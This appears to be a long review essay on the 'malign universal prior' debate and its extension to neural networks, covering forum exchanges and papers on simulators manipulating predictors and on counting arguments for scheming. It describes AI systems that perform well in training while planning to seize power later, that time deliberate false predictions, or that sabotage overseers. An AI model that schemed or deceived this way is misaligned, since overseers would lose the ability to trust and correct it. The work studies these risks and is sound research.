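Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Christiano replied with a case where the number of questions grows as 1/w. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted programs, one honest and 999 malign, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the malign programs recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single malign program objects to the correct action and the rest support it. Every decision then produces the same 999-to-1 split, so the imitator has to ask about nearly every decision. Christiano thought w would probably be less than 2^(-10^14) for a real person,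 which would require far too many questions to be practical.

Cohen accepted the example but considered it unrealistic. At first, he argued, most programs would predict badly, and each answer would eliminate a large share of them. If each answer eliminates half, 100 answers reduce 2^100 programs to one. The number of questions would depend on the weight of malign programs relative to the honest one only when all the remaining programs predict well.

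Kosoy sketched a method with this property for a demonstrator who never acts randomly and has two possible actions. It assumes that the malign programs have a combined prior weight of at most ε, and that the correct program has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts when the programs that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, or when no remaining program predicts the other, and otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

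At first the imitator asks only when the two sides have almost equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half the total. After roughly log₂(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is about ε. Each further question eliminates at least one program of weight δ or more, so the imitator can ask only about ε/δ more. If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is one in a million, it asks about 10 questions and then up to 1,000 more.

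Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions in the deterministic case, but he thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. With programs a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest one needed 100 bits more than a malign one. Cohen expected honest programs to be shorter, since a malign one already contains a part that works out the right answer. Christiano replied that part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole, since a short program might generate a much longer program and then run it.

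They also disagreed about whether malign programs would make the demonstrator answer too many questions. If a billion malign programs each rebel at a different moment, the demonstrator has to answer a billion questions. Cohen argued that a program that rebels early loses its weight and gains nothing by making the demonstrator answer questions, so each would prefer to let the others go first. Hubinger thought the programs might coordinate.

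### Hiding which machine defines the prior

Agents have an advantage if they know which universal machine people use to define the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers hiding this choice. People could let very precise historical data determine the machine, so that agents would have to simulate that history in detail to identify the machine. If there are 2^100 equally likely machines and the agents can only guess, they lose 100 bits, which is more than their 90-bit lead in the earlier ledger.

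Xu points out that some civilisations may be able to simulate the history. Coordination between civilisations could also defeat the plan. Suppose there are 1,000 possible machines, and each gives a large weight to a different civilisation's universe. A civilisation acting alone has a one in 1,000 chance of making a difference, and may not bother. But if all 1,000 agree through acausal trade to promote a compromise between their goals, then whichever machine people use, the civilisation with the most weight on it steers the prediction on behalf of them all.

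Xu also speculates that nobody might manipulate the prior, because they would have no reason to if people everywhere concluded that it was malign and refused to use it. This argument fails if some universe has so much computing power that its inhabitants start to rely on a close approximation of the prior before anyone notices the danger.

### Why the observer's position takes so many bits

Xu attributes the problem partly to the universal prior's strange measure of simplicity. Kosoy disagrees in her review of his post. In her view, any AI is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, has cartesian hypotheses, and can work out what kinds of civilisation exist in simple universes. A cartesian hypothesis describes the AI's inputs and outputs as if the AI stood outside the world.

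A cartesian hypothesis needs both laws of physics and a bridge rule, which translates the physical state of the world into the AI's observations. This rule is long for a camera on Earth, but simulators can use a channel with a short description, such as the spins of certain electrons. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy supposes that this saves 100 bits. The AI would then consider the simulation 2^100 times as likely as the ordinary world.

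The saving is closely related to the anthropic update, because simulators who want to influence the AI have a reason to choose its camera, while an ordinary hypothesis has to specify the camera without any such reason.

Kosoy also told Filan about a stranger consequence of cartesian hypotheses. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black, the AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of physics would have to refer to one particular camera. For a cartesian AI, "all pixels black" is a very simple condition, so the hypothesis takes only slightly longer to describe than ordinary physics.

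This diagnosis implies that speed priors and neural networks are also vulnerable, because an AI can reason about other universes without running them and because, Kosoy thinks, every powerful AI needs some preference for simple explanations. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak for such reasoning, because the protection disappears when the AI improves. Her argument is informal, and nobody has measured how many bits a bridge rule takes in a trained network. One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind.

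In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a prior that would allow every hypothesis a complicated bridge rule. A program from the universal prior supplies the physics, and its output passes through the bridge rule, a randomly chosen finite automaton (a machine with a fixed, usually very large, number of internal states). Because every hypothesis gets a complicated bridge rule, simulators gain little from a channel with a short description. Christiano worried that agents could exploit any mistake left in such a prior. He preferred a predictor that could notice the same things about its situation as the agents do.

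### An agent that looks for its own code

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel go further and try to do without separate bridge rules. Their agent's hypotheses describe the world as a whole, without reference to the agent's point of view, and cover both its physical state and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations a universe fitting a given hypothesis runs.

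The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for places in the universe where that code runs. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. A hypothesis about our universe therefore no longer needs extra bits to describe one particular camera, and simulators gain nothing from a channel that is easier to describe.

The theory replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. Suppose an agent could learn to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence but not the odd ones. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the even bits too. A set of distributions can leave the probabilities of the odd bits entirely unspecified. The bridge transform also needs this freedom, because if the agent were already certain what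 every program outputs, the transform would treat almost every program as running in every universe.

Kosoy told Filan that she expects physicalist agents in the same universe to reach the same beliefs, because none of them treats its own viewpoint as special. If she is right, an AI couldn't conclude that it lives in a simulation while the people around it, with the same evidence, conclude that they don't. This is a conjecture, and she still wanted to prove regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while it learns. It is also unknown in general how much computation such an agent would need. The theory also doesn't let the agent prefer that a computation not run, although most people would prefer that nobody run a simulation of torture.

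The problem Taylor raised with naturalised induction also seems to remain. Simulators who run the agent's real code create more places where that code receives inputs, and an agent that searches for its own code will find them. As Kosoy argued in reply to Taylor, the agent can still act sensibly if it cares mainly about the copy whose choices have the largest effects, but someone first has to give it the right goals.

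## The argument re-examined, 2022–2026

People who design replacements for the universal prior assume that it is malign. From 2022, several writers re-examined that assumption. In *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It’s not a big deal*, Charlie Steiner (2022) at first expected to find that the prior isn't particularly malign. He thought that, whichever universal machine people choose, the complicated worlds worth influencing would far outnumber the simple worlds whose inhabitants could influence them.

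Agents can gain weight by choosing which worlds to target. Suppose there are 2^1000 equally complicated worlds, and the honest program for each takes 1,000 bits. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so if the simple civilisations spread their efforts evenly over these worlds, the agents aiming at any one of them have a weight of at most 2^-1000, no more than the honest program's. But agents have no reason to do this. If only one world in 2^300 contains anyone who uses the prior for something important, they can ignore the rest and gain 300 bits, which is the anthropic update again.

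Steiner then compared the lengths of the two kinds of program, using what he called wild estimates, and was about 85% confident in the opposite conclusion. His main reservation was that someone might find a clever way to write the laws of physics around the observer. In the earlier ledger, the honest program needs 700 bits to locate and decode the sensor. An encoding that halved this would save 350 bits, more than the agents' 90-bit lead.

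One reader of Steiner's comparison argued that the agents' advantage also shrinks if people can copy the predictor freely, because picking out one user in a universe full of them takes hardly more bits than picking out the universe.

### Gremlins and a machine that counts worlds

In December 2022 Cleo Nardo tried to show that the problem doesn't depend on anything exotic. In the example, Alice finds a box with a red button and suspects that the box makes ice cream. She gives a Solomonoff predictor every fact she knows and asks whether she is right. The box releases gremlins. Some programs in the mixture simulate worlds where gremlins know about Alice's question and want her to press the button. These gremlins send the Alice in their own world a real ice-cream maker. The answer to her question in those worlds is yes, so the predictor reports a higher probability that the box makes ice cream.

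Nardo listed some reasons to think this doesn't matter in practice. One is that a gremlin program m can shift the answer by only about 2^-length(m), which is tiny for a long program. That reason is weak because 2^-length(m) is the program's weight before Alice supplies her evidence. If the gremlins' program has 10,000 bits and the shortest honest program that fits the evidence has 10,020, the gremlins' program has nearly all the posterior weight.

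Nardo then replaced the Solomonoff predictor with a cruder machine that simulates possible worlds one by one. The machine counts the worlds that fit Alice's evidence, counts how many of those contain an ice-cream maker, and outputs the ratio. Suppose 900 worlds without gremlins fit the evidence, and 270 of them, or 30%, contain an ice-cream maker. Another 100 worlds with gremlins also fit the evidence, and in all of these the gremlins have sent an ice-cream maker. The machine outputs 370 out of 1,000, or 37%. The gremlins influence the answer because the machine counts their worlds, and program lengths play no part.

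In this case the gremlins never leave their simulation. Nardo also considered gremlins who exploit a software fault to set the machine's answer to 99%, and gremlins who get out of the machine altogether. Those are ordinary security failures that better software could prevent, but no software can prevent the earlier kind of influence if the machine is supposed to count every world.

Nardo's last step concerns language models. A model answering Alice's question could estimate how many worlds contain an ice-cream maker, or it could predict what a world-counting machine would report. If it predicts the machine's report and assumes that gremlins have inflated the count, its own answer will be inflated too, even though it hasn't simulated any gremlins. Nardo thought that training might well produce either method. But the example gives no reason why a model would adopt an imaginary machine's count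 while predicting that gremlins have inflated it.

### Agents who can't compute what they influence

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in 2024. Christiano's agents search for places where people use the universal prior, but the prior is incomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe can use it and the agents can't simulate anyone using it. They must therefore be looking for people who use some computable substitute, and it's unclear why writing messages into the universal prior would affect those people.

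Suppose the substitute also works by running programs, including the one that contains the agents. To see what its users will do, the agents have to simulate a universe in which someone runs the agents' own universe. That inner copy runs slower than the original, because the agents are also simulating irrelevant galaxies and all the other programs on the list. If it runs a thousand times slower, it will have reached only year ten million when the agents reach year ten billion. The agents would see the users read a message from the agents' distant past, which they can no longer change. They could guess that users will keep reading from the same place, but to choose a message they would have to forecast the users' world far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

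The second half of the objection is that the agents' program is too slow. People adopt a method of prediction because it is useful, and a useful method favours programs that give answers soon, but the agents' program has to simulate a whole universe first. In nostalgebraist's view, then, the agents can't influence something like a speed prior, even though they can reason about it. They can influence the universal prior, but don't understand it well enough to use that influence.

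This objection is too hasty about speed priors, because agents with a large enough advantage in program length keep most of their weight under a logarithmic penalty like the Kt prior's. The objection is much stronger against people who actually run the programs, because they can't wait for a universe to evolve, whatever weight its program has. One commenter pointed out that the agents' programs then contribute nothing to the estimate, but added that someone in a universe with far more computing power could run those programs to the end and would see a distribution that the agents had manipulated.

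Most of the discussion was about whether agents need to run the whole calculation. In nostalgebraist's view, a general puzzle about search lay behind both halves of the objection. If one candidate in a search understands the process well enough to steer it, why not delete the others and consult that one? The argument works only if understanding the search well enough to influence it takes much less power than carrying it out.

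A commenter replied that gaps like this are everywhere, because algorithms for the same task differ enormously in efficiency. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice, and one of them wants more influence than the rest. She can guess how officials decide whom to trust and where her colleagues are weak without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of all ten experts. Someone objected that the other nine can scheme in the same way, so she also has to predict them. The answer was that this makes it an ordinary game, which the best player tends to win.

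Another participant imagined giving several people different measurements of the same pyramid. A good geometer who knows what kind of measurement each person has can work out, without modelling anyone's mind, who can calculate the volume. Agents might reason about users of the prior similarly, by asking what any competent person in a user's position would conclude.

The efficiency reply seems right that steering can take less computation than simulating. But as its author acknowledged, if a predictor already makes the best possible use of its computing power, no program inside it can predict better with the same amount of computation, so agents have no way to gain influence. This limit is close to Christiano's intuition about the smallest circuit, though real methods are rarely that efficient.

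The agents also need to know which approximation to Solomonoff induction people use. Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that computable approximations need not converge. Two civilisations could each use a reasonable approximation and keep making different predictions, so a message designed for one might fail on the other.

### Ever coarser copies

Another defence, by the same author as the efficiency reply, treats the original argument as an idealisation. Theorists often work out what happens in a simplified case and correct for the differences later. If capable agents try to approximate the universal prior, we can assume for simplicity that they succeed.

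In response, nostalgebraist drew on a distinction from applied mathematics between small corrections that change an answer slightly and those that change what kind of answer there is. The equation x − 1 = 0 has one solution. Adding a small term to get 0.01x² + x − 1 = 0 moves that solution only to about 0.99, but a second one appears at about −101. Making the term smaller moves the second solution further away without removing it, so someone who studied the equation without the term would never find it. The example nostalgebraist used was the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft wing, which takes up very little space but greatly affects the forces on the wing.

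If agents inside the universal prior could consult that prior exactly, there would be only one object to study. But agents who can only approximate it consult a rougher version, which contains agents who consult a still rougher one, and so on. If each level adds an error of 1%, a hundred levels could add up to an error as large as the quantity being estimated. Nobody in the discussion knew whether such a series converges, or to what.

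The defender thought it often would, and pointed to chess programs. To choose a move, a program has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's own replies. Some programs limit this regress by simulating random play by both sides after a certain point, and they still choose good moves. This shows that a regress can be harmless in a game with fixed rules and plenty of feedback. But in Christiano's argument, the distant levels include people's decisions about whether to trust the prior, and treating those decisions as random would leave nothing to manipulate.

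The defender also mentioned reflective oracles, a formal device that Christiano had worked on. They address a difficulty resembling Putnam's diagonal argument, which Sterkenburg generalises: a machine given a forecast of its own output can print the opposite. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M print 1 with a probability above p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a machine asks whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always print 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes or no with equal probability.

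A sceptic concluded that agents who tried to communicate through such an oracle would send little more than random bits. The forecast becomes random if the agents act against it, and if they follow it, many forecasts are consistent and the theory doesn't determine which one they get. The defender answered that a partly random forecast can still be informative. If agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the forecast, it has conveyed 99 bits. Both agreed that they needed a proper mathematical model, which neither had.

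One commenter thought nostalgebraist was basically correct, but preferred to call the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. Whether an incomputable prior is malign depends on how people came to have access to it, what sort of approximation they use, and how much anyone else cares about the decisions they base on it. This seems the fairest verdict. The objection shows that the claim about the agents' motives and methods is incomplete until someone specifies who is using which approximation of the prior, but it doesn't refute the claim that agents have a large weight in the prior.

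In a further exchange about motive, some participants suggested dropping the outside user and supposing that everyone lives inside some program and uses the prior to work out which one. nostalgebraist pointed out that manipulators and victims would then be in the same position. Agents who decide to manipulate others should expect agents who think alike to manipulate them, and all of them would be better off trusting a prior that nobody corrupts. The reply was that some civilisations may be both powerful and naive, and therefore still worth deceiving.

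### An oracle that suspects it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024) thought the universal prior had been a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines people who have built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what they will observe after each decision they might make. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, they ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in.

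On the ordinary evidence, war would turn out well and the concessions would be unjust and very damaging. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, because only its observations need to be simulated. For every real crisis there might be millions of simulated ones, most likely run to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle estimates what civilisations tend to value and concludes that the aliens' values are more common than the humans'. Most simulators would therefore show it a disappointed president after a war and a satisfied one after concessions, so it predicts those outcomes.

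Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million simulations for each real case and that 55% of the simulators side with the aliens.

| | President approves after war | President approves after concessions |
|---|---|---|
| In the real world | 95% | 20% |
| In the simulations | 45% | 55% |
| Oracle's forecast | 45% | 55% |
| Forecast if the real case counts a billion times as much as each simulation | 95% | 20% |

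The oracle needs to believe three things, none of which involves program lengths or Turing machines. It must believe that simulations of its situation outnumber the real one, that the simulators are running them to influence its answer, and that it can infer something about what the simulators want.

People relying on the oracle might not share its conclusion. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. To him, his own existence is good evidence against the oracle's theory. The oracle doesn't have this evidence, because a simulation of the oracle alone could include the farmer's complaint.

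However, Matolcsi doesn't think correcting this disagreement would be enough. Simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what influence over the future of a universe is worth. He mostly blames the question people asked. They wanted to make a good decision, and a decision matters far more in the real world, where it affects whole galaxies, than in a small simulation that will soon end. When each case is weighted by its importance, as in the last row of the table, the simulators' influence disappears. Matolcsi gives a decent chance to seeing a message in the sky from simulators who thank him for his work. By the same reasoning, though, he wouldn't take a $100 bet on it, because the money would be worthless in the worlds where the message appears.

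The universal prior becomes relevant when the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real and simulated oracles, and "most of them" has no meaning without a way to weight them. One option is to give more weight to universes, and moments within them, that have shorter descriptions. Matolcsi takes the Solomonoff prior to be this weighting. Under it, simulators don't need to run many simulations, because they can run one in a place with a very short description. Matolcsi finds it strange to give some moments more weight because they are easier to specify, but has no better measure.

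If he is right, several long disputes matter less. It doesn't matter whether life can evolve in very simple universes, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The prior's incomputability doesn't matter either, because the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about which simulators exist. Replacing the universal prior with a speed prior wouldn't help if the new predictor could still reason about simulations.

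The weakest premise is that the oracle can infer the simulators' values. Several commenters argued that for every simulator who wants one thing there may be another who wants the opposite, so the oracle should ignore them all. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values. This is a good reply to the claim that the simulators' wishes cancel out, but it doesn't help the oracle with territorial demands. For those, the oracle would have to know which values are more common across universes it has never seen, and a small error could reverse its answer. In the table, the forecast reverses if the simulators' support for the aliens falls from 55% to 45%.

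Another commenter suggested designing an oracle that aims to be accurate for its makers in the real universe, whatever its accuracy in simulations. This is the last row of the table with all the weight on the real case. It avoids the problem if designers can build such an aim into a predictor, which may be harder than training it to predict its observations. Matolcsi said that probably none of this matters in practice in the near future, and agreed with a critic that training wouldn't produce an oracle like the one in his story.

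### Adversaria and Predictoria

Cole Wyeth was among those who found Christiano's argument too informal to believe, because people easily misjudge program lengths by intuition. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he moved partway towards it. He used to think the universal prior simply represented correct reasoning. On that view, if the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation, people should too, and this involved no attack.

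Conversations with Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and others, and especially with Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the universal prior has a flaw. Whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe, probably a computer attached to some sensors, but this assumption isn't built into the prior. The prior doesn't favour data from such sensors over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. This objection is a version of Kosoy's complaint about cartesian hypotheses.

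Wyeth imagines two universes. In Predictoria, someone uses the universal prior. Adversaria is a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria up to an important decision and then interfere. An honest program has to describe Predictoria's physics and then single out one sensor on one planet, and it needs extra bits to specify that the sensor belongs to a thinking machine. Adversaria's inhabitants save those extra bits because they care only about influencing decision-makers and so never consider stars and dust clouds. A predictor conditioned on the fact that it runs on a computer could save them too. The universal prior isn't conditioned on that fact, so it gives Adversaria too much weight.

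Wyeth's post quotes an argument by Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, that the two explanations take nearly the same number of bits. Suppose both universes have the same laws of physics, P, and differ only in how they start:

$$\text{real: } K(P) + K(\text{start of Predictoria} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

$$\text{simulated: } K(P) + K(\text{start of Adversaria} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

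Adversaria's technology develops from the starting state, so it adds nothing to the second line. Wei Dai concludes that if the lines are about equal and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together far outweigh the real planet.

In the comments, Wyeth denied that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. A pointer has to distinguish each simulation from the others. Picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so each simulation's weight falls by a factor of about a trillion, which cancels the gain from having so many. Running more simulations therefore doesn't by itself increase their total weight under the universal prior, though it does in Matolcsi's version for a finite universe.

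The program for a simulation also has to specify when Adversaria interferes. Fewer than about two million moments have a description of 20 bits or less, however long history lasts, so moments with such short descriptions eventually become rare. If nothing strange happens at those moments, the user learns that this is not the kind of simulation that anyone interferes with. Wei Dai had already argued that Adversaria could keep its weight by repeatedly starting new simulations from the latest undisturbed state. Wyeth thinks the learning argument holds in the long run but that the learning is slow, so a predictor might give the threat substantial weight for many years, particularly around important decisions.

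He also argues that Adversaria's lead can't be very large. Adversaria is full of intelligent life, so its physics can serve as a short definition of intelligence. An honest program could include that physics purely as a definition and use it to find the thinking machine in Predictoria. If the physics takes 200 bits and the instructions for using it as a definition take another 30, the honest program needs at most 230 bits to do what Adversaria does with 200. Cohen had argued in 2021 that an honest program could copy the agents' advantage, and this is a concrete way to do it. But a 30-bit lead would still give the agents a billion times the weight, so the bound is reassuring only if those instructions are very short.

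Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, because so many conditions must hold. Adversaria must have simple physics, and life must evolve there rather than be written into the program, since a program that already specified intelligence could find the user directly. Demski noticed that life must also appear fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take many bits. Christiano had relied on some enormous numbers having short descriptions, but Wyeth suspects that such a fix leads back to writing intelligence into the program. The inhabitants must care about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake, and they need a great deal of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators, although none of them can compute the prior they are trying to influence.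 Predictoria must be computable, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria.

Wyeth compares the whole argument to one for the existence of God. In that argument, it is surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in others like itself, and one should find out what it wants. Being a thinking being is much less surprising to someone who already knows that only thinking beings ask such questions.

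His diagnosis explains one advantage that agents have, but correcting the mistake wouldn't remove the problem. Taylor had already argued, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, that even if a predictor knows it is a physical object, simulators can exploit it by building many more predictors with the same data. Matolcsi's oracle suspects that it is in a simulation because it knows it is running on a computer.

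### Refusing to be influenced, and limiting the programs

Some readers of Wyeth's post blamed the way agents make decisions, not the prior. They argued that simulators have a reason to act only if they expect to change what someone does. An agent that firmly refuses to respond gives them no reason to start, so it needn't expect to be in their simulation. A critic answered that an agent must have beliefs before it can reason about the simulators' strategy. To the agent, manipulated beliefs are simply its best estimate of how the world works, so they don't look like an enemy's message.

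Wyeth himself expected experience to correct many of these beliefs. If simulators seem to promise a reward and it never arrives, the hypothesis that they exist loses weight. He noted that threats can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. Another commenter pointed out that the evidence from a failed promise may come too late if the simulators had demanded an irreversible act, such as handing over power.

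A different proposal was to replace the incomputable prior with a cut-off version that gives equal weight to all programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps. The commenter who favoured it pointed out that the usual guarantee still holds. If some program P\* within those limits predicts well, the cut-off predictor's total extra loss is at most about K(P\*) bits. A civilisation that takes 10^120 steps to evolve would be excluded.

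A critic replied that any honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning would be ruled out too. Only approximations and shortcuts would be left, and the best of them might be a short program that does its own learning, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The proposer doubted this, because the shortest way to write a general predictor is almost never to put it inside another one. The critic answered that a moderately complicated world can easily need a longer description than a program that learns about it.

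They also disagreed about whether the guarantee rules out programs with goals of their own. The proposer relied on it to do so. The critic doubted that it could, because a program that predicts almost everything correctly stays far within the limit on total loss and can choose when to make its few false predictions. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the guarantee could exclude such programs. The critic is right on this point, since the cut-off guarantee, like Solomonoff's, limits the total loss but not its timing.

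## Whether the argument applies to neural networks, 2020–2026

People who need predictions train neural networks instead of running every short program, even within limits on length and time. A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple calculations, usually in layers, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit the data. A vast number of parameter settings would usually fit equally well, and researchers call the tendency to find some rather than others the network's inductive bias. This bias plays the role of the prior in Solomonoff induction, so agents matter here only if it favours settings that contain them.

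### A better prior inside a worse one

In a 2020 essay, Christiano extended his worry to the prior people implicitly use when they fit a network to data. He thought it was the wrong prior, because networks need a lot of data and generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. He suspected that the prior does worse on some kinds of question and that agents with simple goals may never need to answer them, which could put safe AI systems at a disadvantage to unsafe ones.

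He also thought that when a prior is poor, a program that uses a better one can gain an advantage. An intelligent reasoner can improve on "draw a random program" before seeing any data, for instance by ruling out worlds in which nobody exists to ask the question. Suppose some data take 10,000 bits to describe directly, but only 9,000 bits using a better prior that a reasoner has worked out. If specifying the reasoner takes 400 bits, describing the data through it takes 9,400 bits in total, 600 fewer than describing them directly.

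The network's behaviour in new situations then depends on the reasoner's goals. Many goals would give it a reason to predict well while people can check its predictions, but few would keep it honest once they no longer can. Christiano preferred to solve this by giving the outer system a prior so good that no program inside it could do better.

This version needs no simulated universe, which makes it more relevant to networks than the 2016 argument. But Christiano worked it out for universal priors and simply stated that the same points apply to networks, which can also represent a very broad range of hypotheses. He thought the problem was a huge obstacle in theory but was unsure how serious it would be in practice.

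### Circuits of fixed size

Belrose and Pope (2024) rejected this way of reasoning about networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main target was an argument about scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument holds that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it perform well without scheming, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

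Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so more than 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. Almost all of them are useless on any other problem, yet trained networks do solve new ones.

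Networks can also represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, so training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data.

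In the discussion below the essay, Belrose and Pope's side was equally sceptical of arguments about program length. They argued that training adjusts the parameters of a single circuit whose structure, size and running time stay the same, rather than searching through Turing machines or circuits of different sizes. On this view, the universal prior, speed priors and circuit priors are all irrelevant. The universal prior might well be malign, but that would be a reason not to model machine learning with it. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

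Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict such arguments to algorithms of one fixed size, and that he usually does. He gave no details, but the counting that gives short programs more weight in the universal prior also works for a fixed circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If one behaviour requires particular values for 100 of them and another for 200, then 2^100 times as many settings produce the first as the second.

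Hubinger also used this kind of counting to defend the argument about deception. Suppose an honest model and a deceptive one share the same knowledge and search procedure, and differ only in their objectives. Suppose also that the honest objective takes 50 bits to specify, while a deceptive model needs 20 bits to make its objective a long-term one and another 60 to specify which one. Any particular deceptive objective then takes 80 bits and is less likely than the honest one. But there are 2^60 such objectives, and any of them would make the model deceptive, so their combined weight is 2^-20, compared with 2^-50 for the honest objective.

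The same method predicts that networks won't just memorise, because a rule that covers all the data leaves more bits free than a list of answers does. Hubinger therefore thought networks' success at generalising made deception more likely, since deception may be a simple strategy that fits a lot of data.

His calculation assumes that a model has a separate slot for its objective, and that "long-term" takes fewer bits than the honest objective. Belrose and Pope dispute that there is such a slot. They argue that networks do better when training shapes the whole network for its task, and that a goal is usually a convenient summary of many learned habits. They add that even an explicit inner objective might not produce a schemer. In their example, a hospital system generates many possible treatment plans and picks the one that a trained classifier considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit.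 If it generates vastly more plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital.

The two sides disagreed less on the main technical question than it seemed. Hubinger said that counting program lengths was "clearly egregiously wrong" about networks in some respects. He would have preferred to count actual parameter settings but thought nobody understood them well enough, and one of his critics agreed.

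The fixed running time of neural networks is a strong objection to one part of the argument. A network with 1,000 layers can't simulate 10^120 steps of another universe, so no civilisation can evolve inside it. But the network could still be an optimiser itself, and its fixed size doesn't prevent a bias towards simple behaviour.

### A thousandth of the compute

Speed also matters for a network with a fixed running time, because any steps it uses for plotting are unavailable for its task. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computation this plotting takes. A schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its goals, and keep checking whether it is time to act. It may also try to sabotage its overseers in the meantime, which takes more computation.

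Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to perform well, the decision uses around 0.1% of the computation available for the task. The schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest model. But a capable model already represents concepts such as honesty, so an honest goal only has to point to one of them, which Carlsmith assumes takes at most a millionth of the parameters (0.0001%). He concludes that the schemer probably loses more from the extra computation than it gains from the simpler goal.

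The two percentages refer to different resources, however. The conclusion holds unless saving a given fraction of the parameters is more than 1,000 times as valuable as saving the same fraction of the computation. The Kt prior, for example, gives the opposite result. It counts 0.1% more running time as about 0.0014 bits, so a schemer whose goal was even one bit shorter would be favoured. Nobody has measured the rate at which training trades one resource for the other.

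Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and points out that both effects may be too small to matter. The point at which developers stop training, for example, could make more difference than either. He also lists ways a model might avoid the speed penalty, such as doing the extra reasoning in parallel with its task or keeping the conclusion in memory.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser form of the counting argument, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves a substantial probability as long as nobody knows what training favours. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines a man called Bob who eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob once played golf, even though the city has more cinemas than golf courses, reveals little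 about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that the failure of networks to overfit is little evidence about scheming until someone identifies what training favours and shows that schemers lack it.

### When the running time is no longer fixed

Both Carlsmith's estimate and the objection from fixed running time describe a network that answers in a single pass. Many models now reason step by step, writing intermediate text and reading it back until they reach an answer. Each pass still takes a fixed time, but the number of passes varies. If each pass takes 10,000 sequential steps and the model writes 100,000 words or word fragments, one per pass, the total is a billion steps.

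The text a model writes also serves as memory. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain that adding loops and an external memory to a circuit makes it a universal Turing machine, and that models that write out their reasoning are moving in this direction. Even within one pass, the number of layers isn't always a strict limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can imitate a simple machine with a fixed number of states using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

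The parameters of a model that reasons in words before answering still form a circuit of fixed size. But the procedures it carries out can differ greatly in length and running time, so the trade-off between them returns. Long reasoning incurs no penalty if training rewards only the final answer, but developers who subtract reward for each word are in practice applying a time penalty, similar to Shavit's proposal to limit computation per action.

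Carlsmith's speed penalty also becomes much smaller. A model that works out its strategy once and then refers back to the text uses ten steps out of a billion for this, or 0.000001%. But the text may reveal the plan. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming harder by making models plan in a form that people can read.

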